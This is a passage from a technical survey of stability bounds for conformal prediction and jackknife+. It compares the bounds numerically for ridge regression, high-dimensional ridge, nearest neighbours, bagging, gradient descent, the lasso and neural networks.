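The bound is loose even in a favourable case, with b = B = λ = 1, h = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the sampling term is 0.37 and the stability term is 0.89, so the bound is vacuous. It is vacuous for every other m too, since the sum is always at least 1.25. With 100 million examples and m = 5,000, the theorem still allows an excess of about 13 percentage points, with a failure probability of 19%. Split conformal with 5,000 held-out examples has an excess of at most 1.7 points, with a failure probability of 5% and no widening.

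The uniform-stability bound also depends on the number of features, p, and a limit on the density of the residuals. Suppose p = 10 and the responses are spread evenly between −1 and 1 regardless of the features, which makes the density 1. With 10,000 examples and u = 4/n, the excess is at most 45 points, with a total failure probability of 10%. With the cited value of u = 16/n, the bound would be vacuous.

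### A better way to use the same stability

Most of the looseness in the (m,n)-stability bounds comes from applying Markov's inequality to the expected change in a prediction. The probability version of Liang and Barber's theorem avoids this step. Its stability term is 2∛(2ν), where ν is the probability that a prediction changes by more than h/2. Pournaderi and Xiang used the expected-change version in their comparison, but the probability version gives a much better bound for ridge regression.

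Since adding m examples never changes a prediction by more than 4m/(n + m), the change stays within h/2 = 0.05 when m is at most n/79. ν is then zero, which leaves only the sampling term. For a fixed h, the excess shrinks like 1/√n and doesn't depend on the number of features. With 10,000 examples, m can be as large as 126, and the excess is 33 points.

We can also use the cancellation between examples. By McDiarmid's inequality, each of the two distances in step 3 rarely exceeds its expected value by much. For n = 10,000 and m = 2,850, the probability that a prediction changes by more than 0.05 is at most two in 100 million, and the excess is 7.6 points. With the same algorithm, assumptions and inflation, chaining gave a vacuous bound.

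| Bound | Widening | Excess, 10,000 examples | Excess, 1 million | Excess, 100 million | Failure probability at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected change, chaining | 0.1 at each end | vacuous | 76 | 30 | 24% |
| Expected change, random data | 0.1 at each end | vacuous | 39 | 12 | 20% |
| Probability version, worst-case change | 0.1 at each end | 33 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 15% |
| Probability version, random data | 0.1 at each end | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 15% |
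| Uniform stability, 10 features | none | 45 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 10% |
| Split conformal, half held out | none | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 5% |

The excess is in percentage points. The first two rows use the best m for each sample size, and the fourth row uses calculations that are not in either paper.

The probability version also works without widening if the response has a bounded density given the features. With evenly spread responses and 10,000 examples, the excess is then about 18 points for any number of features, compared with 45 for the uniform-stability bound with 10 features. So (m,n)-stability also gives the 1/√n rate, up to a logarithmic factor, given a good bound on the probability of a large change, and the rate doesn't require uniform stability.

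### Penalties that leave some signal

A penalty of λ = 1 is very large when feature vectors have length at most 1. In a direction where the features have mean square s, ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the signal. If the features are spread evenly over the unit sphere in 10 dimensions, s is 0.1 in every direction, so ridge regression with λ = 1 keeps 1/11 of the signal. The predictor is very stable mainly because its predictions are all close to zero.

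To keep 90% of the signal, λ must be 1/90. The uniform stability constant then rises from 4/n to about 1,900/n, and the factor in front of Liang and Barber's bound for random data rises from 4 to 16,380. Both the uniform-stability bound and the theorem based on the expected change become vacuous, even with 100 million examples. The probability version for random data still gives an excess of 0.4 points with 100 million examples, but 27 points with a million. The guarantee for split conformal doesn't change, because it doesn't involve λ.

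Ridge regression is far more stable than these constants imply. If the responses are coin flips of ±1 unrelated to the features, the expected change for large n is about 2.3√(m/(n(n + m))), roughly 7,000 times smaller than the bound. The proof allows the inverse matrix to stretch a vector by 1/λ = 90, which would require the features never to vary in some direction. Here they vary equally in all directions, so the true factor is 1/(0.1 + 1/90) = 9. Liang and Barber suspect that practical algorithms in general have better (m,n)-stability than current proofs can show.

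Users often reduce the penalty λ as they collect more data, which weakens the bounds further. Suppose λ shrinks like n^(−r). The excess in the uniform-stability bound goes to zero only if r is below 1/3, because u grows like λ^(−3/2) for small λ. The theorem with the expected change requires r below 1/2. In the convex problems that Feldman and Vondrák considered, a λ of about 1/√n best balanced stability and bias, and at that rate neither bound's excess shrinks. The excess in the probability version for random data does shrink, but only like n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

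As λ goes to zero, the stability constants become infinite, but the coefficients approach the shortest of the vectors that minimise the training error. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (2020) studies this "ridgeless" limit without using a bound that contains 1/λ. As the title indicates, the shortest solution is the most stable exact fit.

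### Sums and averages

Papers scale the penalty differently, so the same λ can correspond to very different amounts of regularization. The formulas above add λ‖w‖² to the average squared error, as do Liang and Barber, Pournaderi and Xiang, and Bousquet and Elisseeff. Bian and Barber add it to the sum. Dividing their λ by n converts it to the average scale, so their penalty of 0.0001 with 500 examples becomes only 0.0000002.

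The scale of the penalty also affects the rates. If the penalty weight used with the summed loss stays fixed as n grows, the equivalent weight λ for the average loss shrinks like 1/n. The product λn in the stability constant then stays the same, so the bound on the effect of one example never improves.

The formulas don't strictly apply to the running example, because its 125 normally distributed features and its responses are unbounded. Even if every feature vector had its typical squared length of 125, the factor 2b²/(λn) alone would be 2.5 million, while the measured effect of removing one example is about 0.019 at a new point. Least squares is stable here because there are four times as many examples as features, which a bound based only on the penalty doesn't take into account.

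### Choosing the penalty from the data

These bounds all assume that λ is fixed in advance. If we choose λ from the data, replacing one example can also change λ. Suppose we choose between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 by their error on a validation set, again with one feature that always equals 1. If the average training response is 0.5, the two penalties give predictions of about 0.45 and 0.25. If the average validation response is about 0.35, their validation errors are nearly equal, and replacing a single validation example can move the prediction by 0.2, however large the data set is. The uniform stability constant of the whole procedure is therefore at least 0.2. Such near-ties are rare in random data, so average stability can still be good.

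One solution is to choose the penalty on separate data. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, describe a method that splits the training set in two, using one part to find the penalty that gives the shortest prediction sets on average and the other to build the final sets with that penalty. Average coverage stays at 1 − α. Given the first part, λ is a constant, so the stability theorems apply to the second part, but with a smaller n. Splitting the data gives up some of the advantage of full conformal and jackknife+ over split conformal.

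### Approximating full conformal sets with stability bounds

Stability constants can also reduce the computation in full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate value of the response. The training sets for two candidates differ in only one response, so if the algorithm is uniformly stable, the refits are nearly the same and one fit can replace them all. Ndiaye proposed this in 2022 but gave no guaranteed limit on how much larger the resulting prediction sets could be. Razafindrakoto and colleagues give one for kernel regression with a ridge penalty. The kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two feature vectors and determines which functions the method can fit.

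For squared error, an exact formula for the full conformal set already exists. The new method is for losses without such a formula whose slope never exceeds some constant G. An example is the logcosh loss, which behaves like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones. Suppose that k(x, x) is at most κ² for every x. The method then works as follows:

1. Fit the predictor once to the n training examples and the new example, using an arbitrary placeholder such as 0 for the unknown response.
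2. By the strong convexity argument, changing the placeholder to any other value changes every prediction by at most τ = κ²G/(λ(n + 1)).
3. For each candidate, compute all the residuals from this one fit. Each is within τ of the residual that a refit would give.
4. Accept the candidate if it could pass the full conformal test after allowing for these errors, which means lowering its own residual by τ and raising all the others by τ.

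The resulting set always contains the full conformal set and is at most 8τ longer, so its average coverage is at least 1 − α. With κ = G = 1, λ = 0.1 and 999 training examples, τ is 0.01 and the extra length is at most 0.08.

Razafindrakoto and colleagues also found two ways to make the approximation tighter. One replaces G with half the difference between the slopes of the loss for the placeholder and for the candidate, which is often much smaller than G. This shortens the sets but doesn't improve the rate in the worst case. The other uses an influence function, a first-order estimate of how the fit changes when the response changes. For a smooth loss, the remaining error is of order 1/(λ³n²) instead of 1/(λn). If λ shrinks like n^(−r), the new error is smaller only when r is below 1/2.

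The comparison used 100 synthetic data sets of 200 examples, with the logcosh loss and a target coverage of 90%. All the methods covered about 90% of new responses. The sets based on the worst-case constant were about as long on average as those from split conformal with half the data held out, although their length varied less. Using the slopes for each candidate made the sets shorter, and using the influence function made them shorter still, with about 40% more computing time. So with 200 examples, the worst-case constant was too loose for fitting on all the data to give shorter sets on average than split conformal.

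The paper proves only average coverage. But the approximate set contains the full conformal set, so its miscoverage can't be higher for any training set. Any training-conditional guarantee for full conformal prediction with the same algorithm therefore also applies to the approximation.

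## What happens to ridge regression with as many features as observations?

The worst-case stability constant for ridge regression contains the factor b²/(λn), where b is the length of the longest feature vector, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. With 500 independent features of variance 1, b² is about 500 or more, so for 500 examples the factor is at least about 1/λ. The factor doesn't shrink with more examples if the number of features grows at the same rate. *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, 2025) shows that, under a model of the data, ridge regression is still stable in this setting and full conformal prediction reaches its target coverage for nearly every training set.

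### A fit that never settles on the truth

The number of examples n and the number of features d grow together, so that d/n approaches a constant γ. The penalty λ, again on the scale of the average squared error, stays fixed. The response is a linear function of the features, with true coefficients w*, plus independent noise. Each coefficient shrinks like 1/√d, which keeps the signal strength constant. Each feature vector consists of d independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, all multiplied by a bounded positive scale s drawn separately for each example.

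The running example fits this description with s = 1, except that its penalty is near zero. With 500 features and λ = 0.1, the best fixed penalty for prediction in that case, the distance between the fitted and true coefficients is about 1.64, more than half the true vector's length of √10. The distance is the same for larger data sets with as many features as examples.

Gibbs and Candès point out that if the fitted function converged to a fixed function, intervals built from ordinary training residuals would work just as well as full conformal prediction, so a proof based on that convergence couldn't justify the extra computation.

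### The effect of adding one example

Let w be the coefficients fitted to n + 1 examples, w₋ the coefficients fitted without the last example (x, y), and r₋ = y − xᵀw₋ its leave-one-out residual. Let A be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over all n + 1 examples, plus λ times the identity matrix. Each fit makes the gradient of its own objective zero. Subtracting one of these conditions from the other gives the leave-one-out formula

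w − w₋ = A⁻¹( r₋x − λw₋ ) / (n + 1).

To prove in-sample stability, we use this formula to find the change in the prediction at another training point, x₁:

1. The part that comes from λw₋ is at most the length of x₁ times the length of w₋, divided by n + 1. The length of x₁ is of order √d, so this part is of order 1/√n.
2. The other part is r₋ times x₁ᵀA⁻¹x/(n + 1). Here A itself depends on x₁. The Sherman–Morrison identity, which shows how the inverse of a matrix changes when we add a product vvᵀ to it, separates the two. If B is A without the contribution of x₁, then x₁ᵀA⁻¹ = x₁ᵀB⁻¹/(1 + x₁ᵀB⁻¹x₁/(n + 1)). The denominator is at least 1, so replacing A by B can only make the term larger.
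3. With the other feature vectors fixed, x₁ᵀB⁻¹x is a sum of d independent terms with mean zero, which largely cancel. Its typical size is at most of the order of the length of x divided by λ, or √d/λ. After division by n + 1, this is of order 1/√n.
4. The residual r₋ has bounded moments, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the expected size of the product is also of order 1/√n.

At the added example itself, the corresponding term is xᵀA⁻¹x. This is a weighted sum of squares, so nothing cancels, and after division by n + 1 it stays at a constant size.

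A new example moves the coefficients in a direction nearly perpendicular to the other examples' feature vectors, but not to its own. The coefficients can still be inaccurate because small changes accumulate. Replacing all n examples makes n changes of order 1/√n in random directions, which add up to a change of constant size.

| Features | Squared error on new examples | Change at another training example | Change at the added example | Coverage using raw training residuals |
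|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.41 | 0.013 | 0.21 | 80% |
| 250 | 1.91 | 0.017 | 0.47 | 66% |
| 500 | 3.70 | 0.016 | 1.12 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 6.78 | 0.005 | 1.90 | 11% |

The table applies the large-sample formulas to the running example's data, with 500 examples, λ = 0.1 and a 90% target. Each change is the average effect of adding one example. Increasing the number of features from 125 to 1,000 makes predictions much less accurate, but predictions at other training examples remain stable.

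By Liang and Barber's asymptotic theorem, in-sample stability of order 1/√n is enough for full conformal prediction with an inflation that shrinks more slowly, such as n^(−1/4). The theorem also requires stability at all larger sample sizes for the same distribution, with d fixed. The lemma as stated doesn't cover this, but its proof does, because the bound there is of order √d/(λn), which decreases as n grows with d and λ fixed.

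The formula also gives the change at a new point, which matters for jackknife+. This change is about 0.058 with 500 features and also shrinks like 1/√n. Since the noise has a bounded density, jackknife+ doesn't need inflation here.

### From training residuals to test residuals

The same algebra explains why training residuals are too small. Let q = xᵀB⁻¹x/(n + 1), where B is now A without the contribution of x. Applying the leave-one-out formula at x and ignoring the small term with λw₋ gives

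training residual ≈ r₋ / (1 + q).

For large n and d, q is close to s²k, where k is a constant that depends on γ, λ and the distribution of s. The reason is that q averages over d directions in feature space, and the penalty prevents any one direction from contributing too much. If s = 1, k is the positive solution of

λk² + (1 + λ − γ)k = γ.

(At one step, the published proof drops a factor of d/n from this constant, which doesn't affect the conclusions.)

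For 500 features and λ = 0.1, k is 2.70, so a training residual is about 27% of the corresponding leave-one-out residual. This share varies little between examples, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. An interval built from raw training residuals is therefore 27% as wide as it should be and covers 34% of new responses. For least squares with fewer features than examples, the share is 1 − d/n, or 75% in the original running example.

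Full conformal prediction avoids this problem because the new example is part of the fit, so its residual shrinks by the same factor as the others.

### Coverage that converges to the target

Gibbs and Candès proved that the coverage of ordinary full conformal prediction, given the training set, converges in probability to 1 − α. There is no inflation, and the result rules out overcoverage as well as undercoverage. In outline:

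1. With the training set fixed, the leave-one-out residual of a new example is its noise plus s times a weighted sum of d independent entries. The weights are the errors in the coefficients. None of them dominates, so the sum is approximately normal, and its variance is the squared distance between w₋ and w*.
2. That distance converges to a constant. Different training sets give different coefficients, but they are all about equally far from the truth, so the distribution of the new residual is nearly the same for all of them.
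3. Any two residuals are nearly independent, because removing both examples from the fit barely changes either leave-one-out residual. The distribution of the n + 1 residuals in one data set therefore approaches that same limit, and so does the acceptance threshold.
4. The new residual and the threshold now refer to the same limiting distribution, so the probability of acceptance approaches 1 − α.

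Stability alone isn't enough for this result, because many residuals could still lie just above or below the threshold. Here the noise has a bounded density, and dividing by 1 + s²k compresses it by a limited factor, so the residuals can't cluster too tightly around one value. The kind of density condition that Amann had to assume therefore follows from the model.

The uncorrected method fits the predictor to the training set alone and compares the new example's residual with the raw training residuals. Its coverage also converges to a constant, but that constant is strictly below 1 − α, so more data doesn't help as long as d/n stays the same. Split conformal would solve that problem, but its intervals are wider. With 500 features and λ = 0.1, an even split gives a half-width of about 4.28, compared with about 3.16 for full conformal.

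Gibbs and Candès tested these predictions with normal features, s uniform between 0 and 1, noise of variance 1, normal coefficients with variance 1/d, and λ = 0.1. For each setting, they drew 100 training sets and estimated the miscoverage of each from 2,000 new examples. With 200 examples, the uncorrected method undercovered even with only 10 or 20 features. The limiting formula gives coverage of about 89% for 10 features, 87% for 20, and 60% for 200. With 800 examples, the coverage of both methods was already tightly concentrated around the predicted values.

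The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't provide a failure probability for a particular n. It also assumes that the linear model is correct, that the noise doesn't depend on the features, and that the features are uncorrelated. Gibbs and Candès expect similar results for correlated features but did not prove them. If the model is wrong, full conformal prediction still has its marginal guarantee, provided the penalty is fixed in advance.

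### Tuning the penalty on the training set

Choosing λ from the data can make ridge regression unstable, but Gibbs and Candès proved that this does not harm coverage in their setting. The user may choose λ from the n training examples by any method, provided it is then kept fixed for every new example and candidate value. The chosen λ must stay above some positive constant with probability approaching 1, but it need not be stable or converge.

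The proof shows that the approximations for the residuals and the threshold hold simultaneously for all penalties above that limit. If a near-tie moves the choice from one penalty to another, the predictions may jump, but coverage is close to 1 − α under both. The new example isn't used for tuning, so the procedure no longer treats all n + 1 examples alike and loses the exact marginal guarantee. But the user tunes only once, instead of once per candidate, and doesn't have to set data aside.

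In a simulation with four times as many examples as features, λ was chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation from a grid of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 2. Coverage approached 90% about as quickly as with λ fixed at 0.1. The theorem excludes λ = 0, which is in the grid and corresponds to ordinary least squares, but least squares is stable with this many examples per feature.

### Why a near-zero penalty is different

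Full conformal prediction failed in Bian and Barber's simulation with 500 examples and 500 features. The ridge penalty in that simulation was half a million times smaller than 0.1 on the scale used here. The penalty would also shrink like 1/n in larger data sets, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

Liang and Barber attribute the failure to ill-conditioning, which a fixed penalty prevents. The penalty limits the weight of each direction in the average that defines q to 1/λ, or 10 for λ = 0.1. With almost no penalty, a single direction in which the training features hardly vary can outweigh the other 499, and q no longer settles near a constant.

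The extreme case is full conformal prediction with plain least squares, which fits 500 coefficients to 501 examples. The features then determine the residuals up to a common factor. The candidate value affects only that factor, so it can't change the ranking of the residuals. Full conformal therefore accepts either every candidate value or only the one that makes all residuals zero.

Averaged over training sets, the method accepts every candidate response 90% of the time. For a given training set, the share depends mainly on how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. The less they vary there, the more strongly a new example pulls the fit towards its own response, which makes its residual small and the candidate acceptable. The amount of variation in that direction is random, and this randomness does not average out in larger data sets with as many features as examples.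 A penalty as small as Bian and Barber's should change these results only slightly.

In-sample stability measured in the units of the response doesn't reveal the problem. Adding an example changes the predictions at training points by only a few hundredths, but the residuals there are also a few hundredths, so their ranking can change completely. With λ = 0.1, the typical change is 0.016 and the training residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.52.

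### Other losses, the lasso and quantile regression

Gibbs and Candès also proved their results for ridge-penalised regression with smooth convex losses whose first three derivatives are bounded, such as smoothed versions of the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors. For a loss L, the training residual t approximately solves

t + s²c·L′(t) = r₋,

where c is a constant. For squared error, this is the division by 1 + s²k again, with k = 2c. For a Huber-type loss, large residuals shrink by a roughly fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion. The proof relies on earlier work by Noureddine El Karoui and needs stronger assumptions, including symmetric noise with a single peak.

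The results for the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, are conjectures. Its penalty is not smooth, and the formula for its residuals comes from informal calculations by Derek Bean and colleagues. In simulations with 800 examples, the predicted average coverage of the uncorrected lasso matched estimates from 10,000 trials. The training-conditional coverage of the full conformal lasso also approached 90%, as conjectured.

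Quantile regression directly estimates an upper limit that 90% of responses should not exceed. Without a penalty, the fit passes exactly through a fraction of about d/n of the examples. Their residuals tie at zero, which makes the ordinary full conformal set cover too often. An earlier method by Gibbs, John Cherian and Candès breaks the ties at random and has an average coverage of exactly 90%. It accepts a candidate below the fitted limit, rejects one above it, and accepts one exactly on it with a probability that depends on how strongly the example influences the fit.

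Its coverage for individual training sets is also conjectured to converge to 90%, and 1,000 simulated trials with 400 examples support this. For normal features with s = 1, the equations behind this conjecture match ones that other researchers had proved for the coefficients and the intercept. Even in that case, nobody has proved the leave-one-out approximation that the coverage argument needs.

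## How stable are other regression methods?

Ridge regression is easier to analyse than most methods because it has an explicit formula. Other methods need different arguments, and some have no useful bound. Liang and Barber simulated four methods to measure how far predictions move when the training data change: nearest neighbours, ridge regression, a decision tree, and a random forest, which averages many trees fitted to random resamples of the data.

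### Four methods in one simulation

Each example has 40 independent features, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The response is sin(x₁) + sin(x₂/2) + … + sin(x₄₀/40) plus noise. The noise is uniform between −1 and 1 for a third of the examples and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the rest, so all responses lie between −1 and about 5.1. The nearest-neighbour method averages the responses of the 20 closest training examples, ridge regression uses λ = 0.01, and the trees make at most eight successive splits. Liang and Barber started with 500 training examples, added m more for each m from 1 to 25, and averaged the change in the prediction at a new point over 1,000 trials.

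The chaining bound was close to the result for nearest neighbours but far too high for the other three methods. In rough calculations for this distribution, the average change for ridge regression is about 0.002 when one example is added and 0.016 when 25 are added. The chaining bound for 25 is about 0.05, about three times the calculated change, because the effects of different examples partly cancel. For nearest neighbours, the changes are about 0.001 and 0.02, and the chaining bound for 25 is about 0.025. The two methods are therefore about equally stable at m = 25, despite their different chaining bounds.

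The decision tree's bound is probably loose for a different reason. One new example can alter an early split and so change the predictions in a whole region. After that, further examples replace one tree with another but don't keep moving the predictions further from the original ones.

The bounds that Liang and Barber proved vary enormously at these settings:

| Method | Bound, 1 added example | Bound, 25 added examples | Largest possible change |
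|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nearest neighbours | 0.020 | 0.48 | 6.1 |
| Average of 100 trees, each fitted to half the data | 0.75 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Single decision tree | none | none | 6.1 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.01 | 340,000 | 1.9 million | about 320 |

The ridge bound is over 100 million times larger than the actual change. Its leading factor grows like b⁴/λ², where b is the length of the longest possible feature vector, and here b² is 40. The tightened version of the formula still gives about 1,300 for one example and 6,500 for 25, both larger than the largest possible change.

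### Nearest neighbours

A new training example affects the prediction at x only if it becomes one of the k nearest neighbours of x. Suppose we add m examples to a training set of n, and all responses lie between −B and B.

1. All n + m examples are equally likely to be among the k nearest, so each new one is a neighbour with probability k/(n + m).
2. On average, mk/(n + m) of the old neighbours are therefore replaced.
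3. Each replacement changes the average of k responses by at most 2B/k.
4. Multiplying the two cancels k, so β_out is at most 2Bm/(n + m).

The same bound holds for β_in, where the test point is one of its own neighbours and the new examples can fill only the other k − 1 places.

The chaining bound is accurate partly because k is small. With k = 20, n = 500 and m = 25, the new examples replace about one neighbour on average, so there is little opportunity for effects to cancel. With k = 200, they would replace about 9.5 neighbours, whose effects would partly cancel, and the bound would be about three times too high.

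### Bagging

Bagging fits the same base algorithm to many random subsamples and averages the predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett showed in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) that this stabilises any base algorithm, with a guarantee that is optimal up to a constant. Liang and Barber extended the result to m added examples. If the base predictions lie between 0 and 1, and we average J fits to subsamples of N out of n examples, then

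β_out(m,n) ≤ √( (m/(4n)) · N/(n + 1 − N) ) + 1/√J.

With half-size subsamples, the first term is about √(m/(4n)). The proof first considers an average over all possible subsamples:

1. The bagged predictor without example i is the average over the subsamples that don't contain i. It differs much from the overall average only if the base predictions depend strongly on whether i is included. A prediction between 0 and 1 can't depend strongly on many different examples at once, so the mean squared effect of a random example is only about 1/(4n).
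2. Suppose we know the larger training set but not which of its examples came last. If we leave out each example in turn and average the resulting bagged predictors, we get back exactly the bagged predictor for the whole set. The expected change is therefore zero, and the changes from successive examples are uncorrelated.
3. Their mean squares add up to about m/(4n), and taking the square root gives the first term.
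4. Using only J subsamples adds an error of at most 1/(2√J) to each of the two predictors.

The last term is often the larger one. With 100 subsamples it is 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000.

Bagging makes even the clock algorithms stable. The hand ends up in each position about equally often across different subsamples, so with enough subsamples the average prediction is nearly the same for almost every training set.

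The price is that each fit sees less data. How much accuracy this costs depends on the base algorithm. The table applies large-sample formulas to the running example, with 500 training examples and a near-zero ridge penalty:

| Features | Squared error, one fit to 500 | One fit to 250 | Average of many fits to 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| 500 | over 1,000 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

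With 125 features, bagging costs almost nothing, because averaging removes the extra noise of the smaller fits. With 500 features, it turns a useless predictor into a reasonable one, although ridge regression with λ = 0.1 does better still, at 3.7. With 1,000 features, bagging makes predictions slightly worse, because each half-size fit misses more of the signal and averaging can't restore it. (The stability theorem itself requires bounded predictions, so for least squares we would have to clip them.)

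The resulting coverage guarantees are weak. The proof bounds the mean squared change, so we can bound the probability of a large change with Chebyshev's inequality and then apply the probability version of the jackknife+ theorem. With enough subsamples and a fixed inflation h, the excess miscoverage shrinks like n^(−1/5), as it does for nearest neighbours. For h = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a 90% target, the bound is still vacuous with a million examples.

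### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent fits a model by repeatedly picking one training example and moving the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces its loss. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that it is uniformly stable if training is short enough. For convex losses, the argument follows two runs on data sets that differ in one example:

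1. Both runs start from the same parameters and pick examples in the same order.
2. When they pick an example that the data sets share, the step does not push the two parameter vectors apart. This requires a smooth convex loss and a step size of at most 2/φ, where φ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change.
3. When they pick the example that differs, each run moves by at most the step size times G, the steepest slope of the loss. The distance grows by at most twice that.
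4. If each pick is random, the second case has probability 1/n at every step. The expected distance at the end is at most 2G/n times the sum of all step sizes, and the loss changes by at most G times the distance.

The uniform stability constant for the expected loss is therefore

u ≤ (2G²/n) × (sum of the step sizes),

which is also how *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) states it. With G = 1, 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, one pass through the data gives u = 0.02 and ten passes give 0.2. If the step size and the number of passes stay fixed as n grows, the sum of the step sizes grows in proportion to n and u never shrinks. Stability of order 1/n needs smaller steps or a strongly convex loss, which pulls the two runs back together.

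Smoothness matters in step 2. Suppose the loss is absolute error, and one run's prediction for a shared example is slightly too high while the other's is slightly too low. Both updates then overshoot the response in opposite directions, so the runs can end up further apart.

Many practitioners use stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, so an example keeps influencing the parameters after its own update. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) shows that this variant is also stable.

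### The lasso

The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and this sparsity conflicts with uniform stability. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that the lasso's uniform stability constant can be no better than the trivial bound for a problem with half as many features. It also reports that the conflict affects every algorithm that encourages sparsity in a certain sense.

Near-duplicate features can make the lasso unstable. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and two features. In the first 999 examples, both features and the response equal 1. In the last example, the first feature and the response equal 1, but the second feature is 0. If the lasso minimizes the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute coefficients, it gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.95 and the second a coefficient of 0, because the first feature fits every example and adding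 the second gains nothing. If we replace the last example with one in which the two feature values are swapped, the coefficients swap too. At a test point where only the first feature is 1, the prediction then drops from 0.95 to 0, and the drop would be the same size in a larger training set built this way.

Ridge regression with the same weight divides the coefficient almost equally between the two features, and the same replacement changes its prediction by about 0.005.

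The example relies on a test point that is very unlike the training data. At a typical point, where both features are 1, the lasso predicts 0.95 either way. Its average stability can therefore be good even though its uniform stability is as bad as possible.

### Neural networks

For neural networks the loss is not convex in the parameters, so step 2 of the argument for gradient descent fails. A step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + ηφ, where η is the step size. Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, derived the resulting bound for R passes through the data. Compared with the convex case, it replaces the factor R with

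κ + κ² + … + κᴿ, where κ is the product of 1 + ηφᵢ over the training examples.

With 342 examples, η = 0.001, φᵢ = 1 and 30 passes, κ is about 1.41 and the sum is about 98,000 instead of 30. Lee and Zhang acknowledge that the bound can be very conservative, and they found that trained networks were often far more stable.

A sharper worst-case calculation would not help for networks that can fit any labels. Uniform stability covers all data sets, including ones with random labels. An algorithm that fits random labels perfectly has a large generalisation gap on them, so its u must be large. The same u applies to the true labels, however well the network predicts them. A small u is possible only if training stops before the network can fit random labels.

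A measure of stability can distinguish the two cases only if it depends on the data distribution. The single-nearest-neighbour rule is a simple stand-in for such a network because it also fits every training set perfectly. With 100 examples whose single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding an example changes the prediction at that example by 1 on average if the labels are random, +1 or −1. If the label equals the feature, the average change is about 0.005. These numbers are also the expected errors on new data, and hence the generalisation gaps. In 2021, Dominic Richards and Ilja Kuzborskij took a distribution-dependent approach to shallow networks, bounding the average stability of gradient descent in terms of the shortest path along which training can reach an exact fit.

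Fitting random labels is less of an obstacle for jackknife+, because the nearest-neighbour rule is stable at new points even with random labels. But Liang and Barber note that most modern algorithms are too complex to determine in theory whether they are stable.

### One fit instead of thousands

*Stable Conformal Prediction Sets* (Ndiaye, 2022) introduced the single-fit approximation of full conformal prediction that Razafindrakoto and colleagues later refined for kernel regression. Ndiaye's method fits the model with a placeholder for the new response and widens the interval to allow for other values.

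Ndiaye tested this on three real data sets and one synthetic one, using absolute-error regression with a ridge penalty. Over 100 repetitions with a 90% target, coverage was between 86% and 90%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. On each data set, the new method, split conformal and a precise approximation of full conformal had the same coverage. The new method was 20 to 30 times faster than the precise approximation, but lost accuracy with small samples, where the constants are large.

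It still needs a separate fit for every new example. Lee and Zhang avoid this by fitting once to the training set alone and correcting for the absence of the new example. If adding that example changes any prediction by at most τ, their interval is the prediction plus or minus the usual quantile of the training residuals, extended by 2τ. They derive τ for several algorithms. In the table, G is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction, b the length of the longest feature vector, w the width of the range of the base predictions, and p the probability that a resample contains a given example.

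| Algorithm | Constant for adding the new example | Constant for changing its response |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, average loss plus λ‖w‖² | 2Gb²/(λ(n + 1)) | the same |
| Linear model, R passes of gradient descent | RηGb² | 2RηGb² |
| Bagging, unlimited resamples | (w/2)√(p/(1 − p)) | not stated |

In the first row, ‖w‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. Lee and Zhang derive the constants in that row using strong convexity for only one of the two fits. Using it for both, as in the derivation for ridge regression, roughly halves the constants. For gradient descent, adding an example inserts one extra step, whereas changing an example's response can reverse a step, which has twice the effect.

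The bagging constant is too large to be useful for ordinary resamples. If we draw n examples with replacement, p is about 0.63 and τ about 0.66w, so the interval grows on each side by more than the range of the predictions. The earlier bound for bagging shrinks with n because it averages over which example we add, while this one must hold for one particular example with any response. Drawing 100 of 10,000 examples for each resample reduces τ to about 0.05w, but each fit then uses only 1% of the data.

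Lee and Zhang's main simulation used 100 training examples with 100 features each to predict 100 new responses. They fit the model with the Huber loss and a ridge penalty, set a target of 90%, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Method | Fits | Coverage | Average length (standard deviation) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal | 100 per candidate value | 89.6% | 3.30 (0.26) | about 5,000 |
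| Split conformal, 70% for fitting | 1 | 90.3% | 3.46 (0.51) | 0.5 |
| Ndiaye's method | 100 | 91.0% | 3.44 (0.26) | 91 |
| Lee and Zhang's method | 1 | 91.0% | 3.44 (0.26) | 1 |

The stability correction accounts for only about 0.08 of the length. On average, the new intervals were barely shorter than those from split conformal, but their length varied half as much. The setting also favours stability, because the features are so small that the penalty leaves at most a few per cent of the signal in any direction, which makes the predictions nearly constant.

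Larger constants can matter a lot in other tasks. Lee and Zhang used gradient descent to select promising candidates from a recruitment data set of 215 people, while limiting the expected share of wrong selections to 10%. The number selected was 67% of the number of qualified candidates with the constant for adding an example, but only 30% with the constant for changing a response, which is twice as large. With a method based on split conformal, it was 63%.

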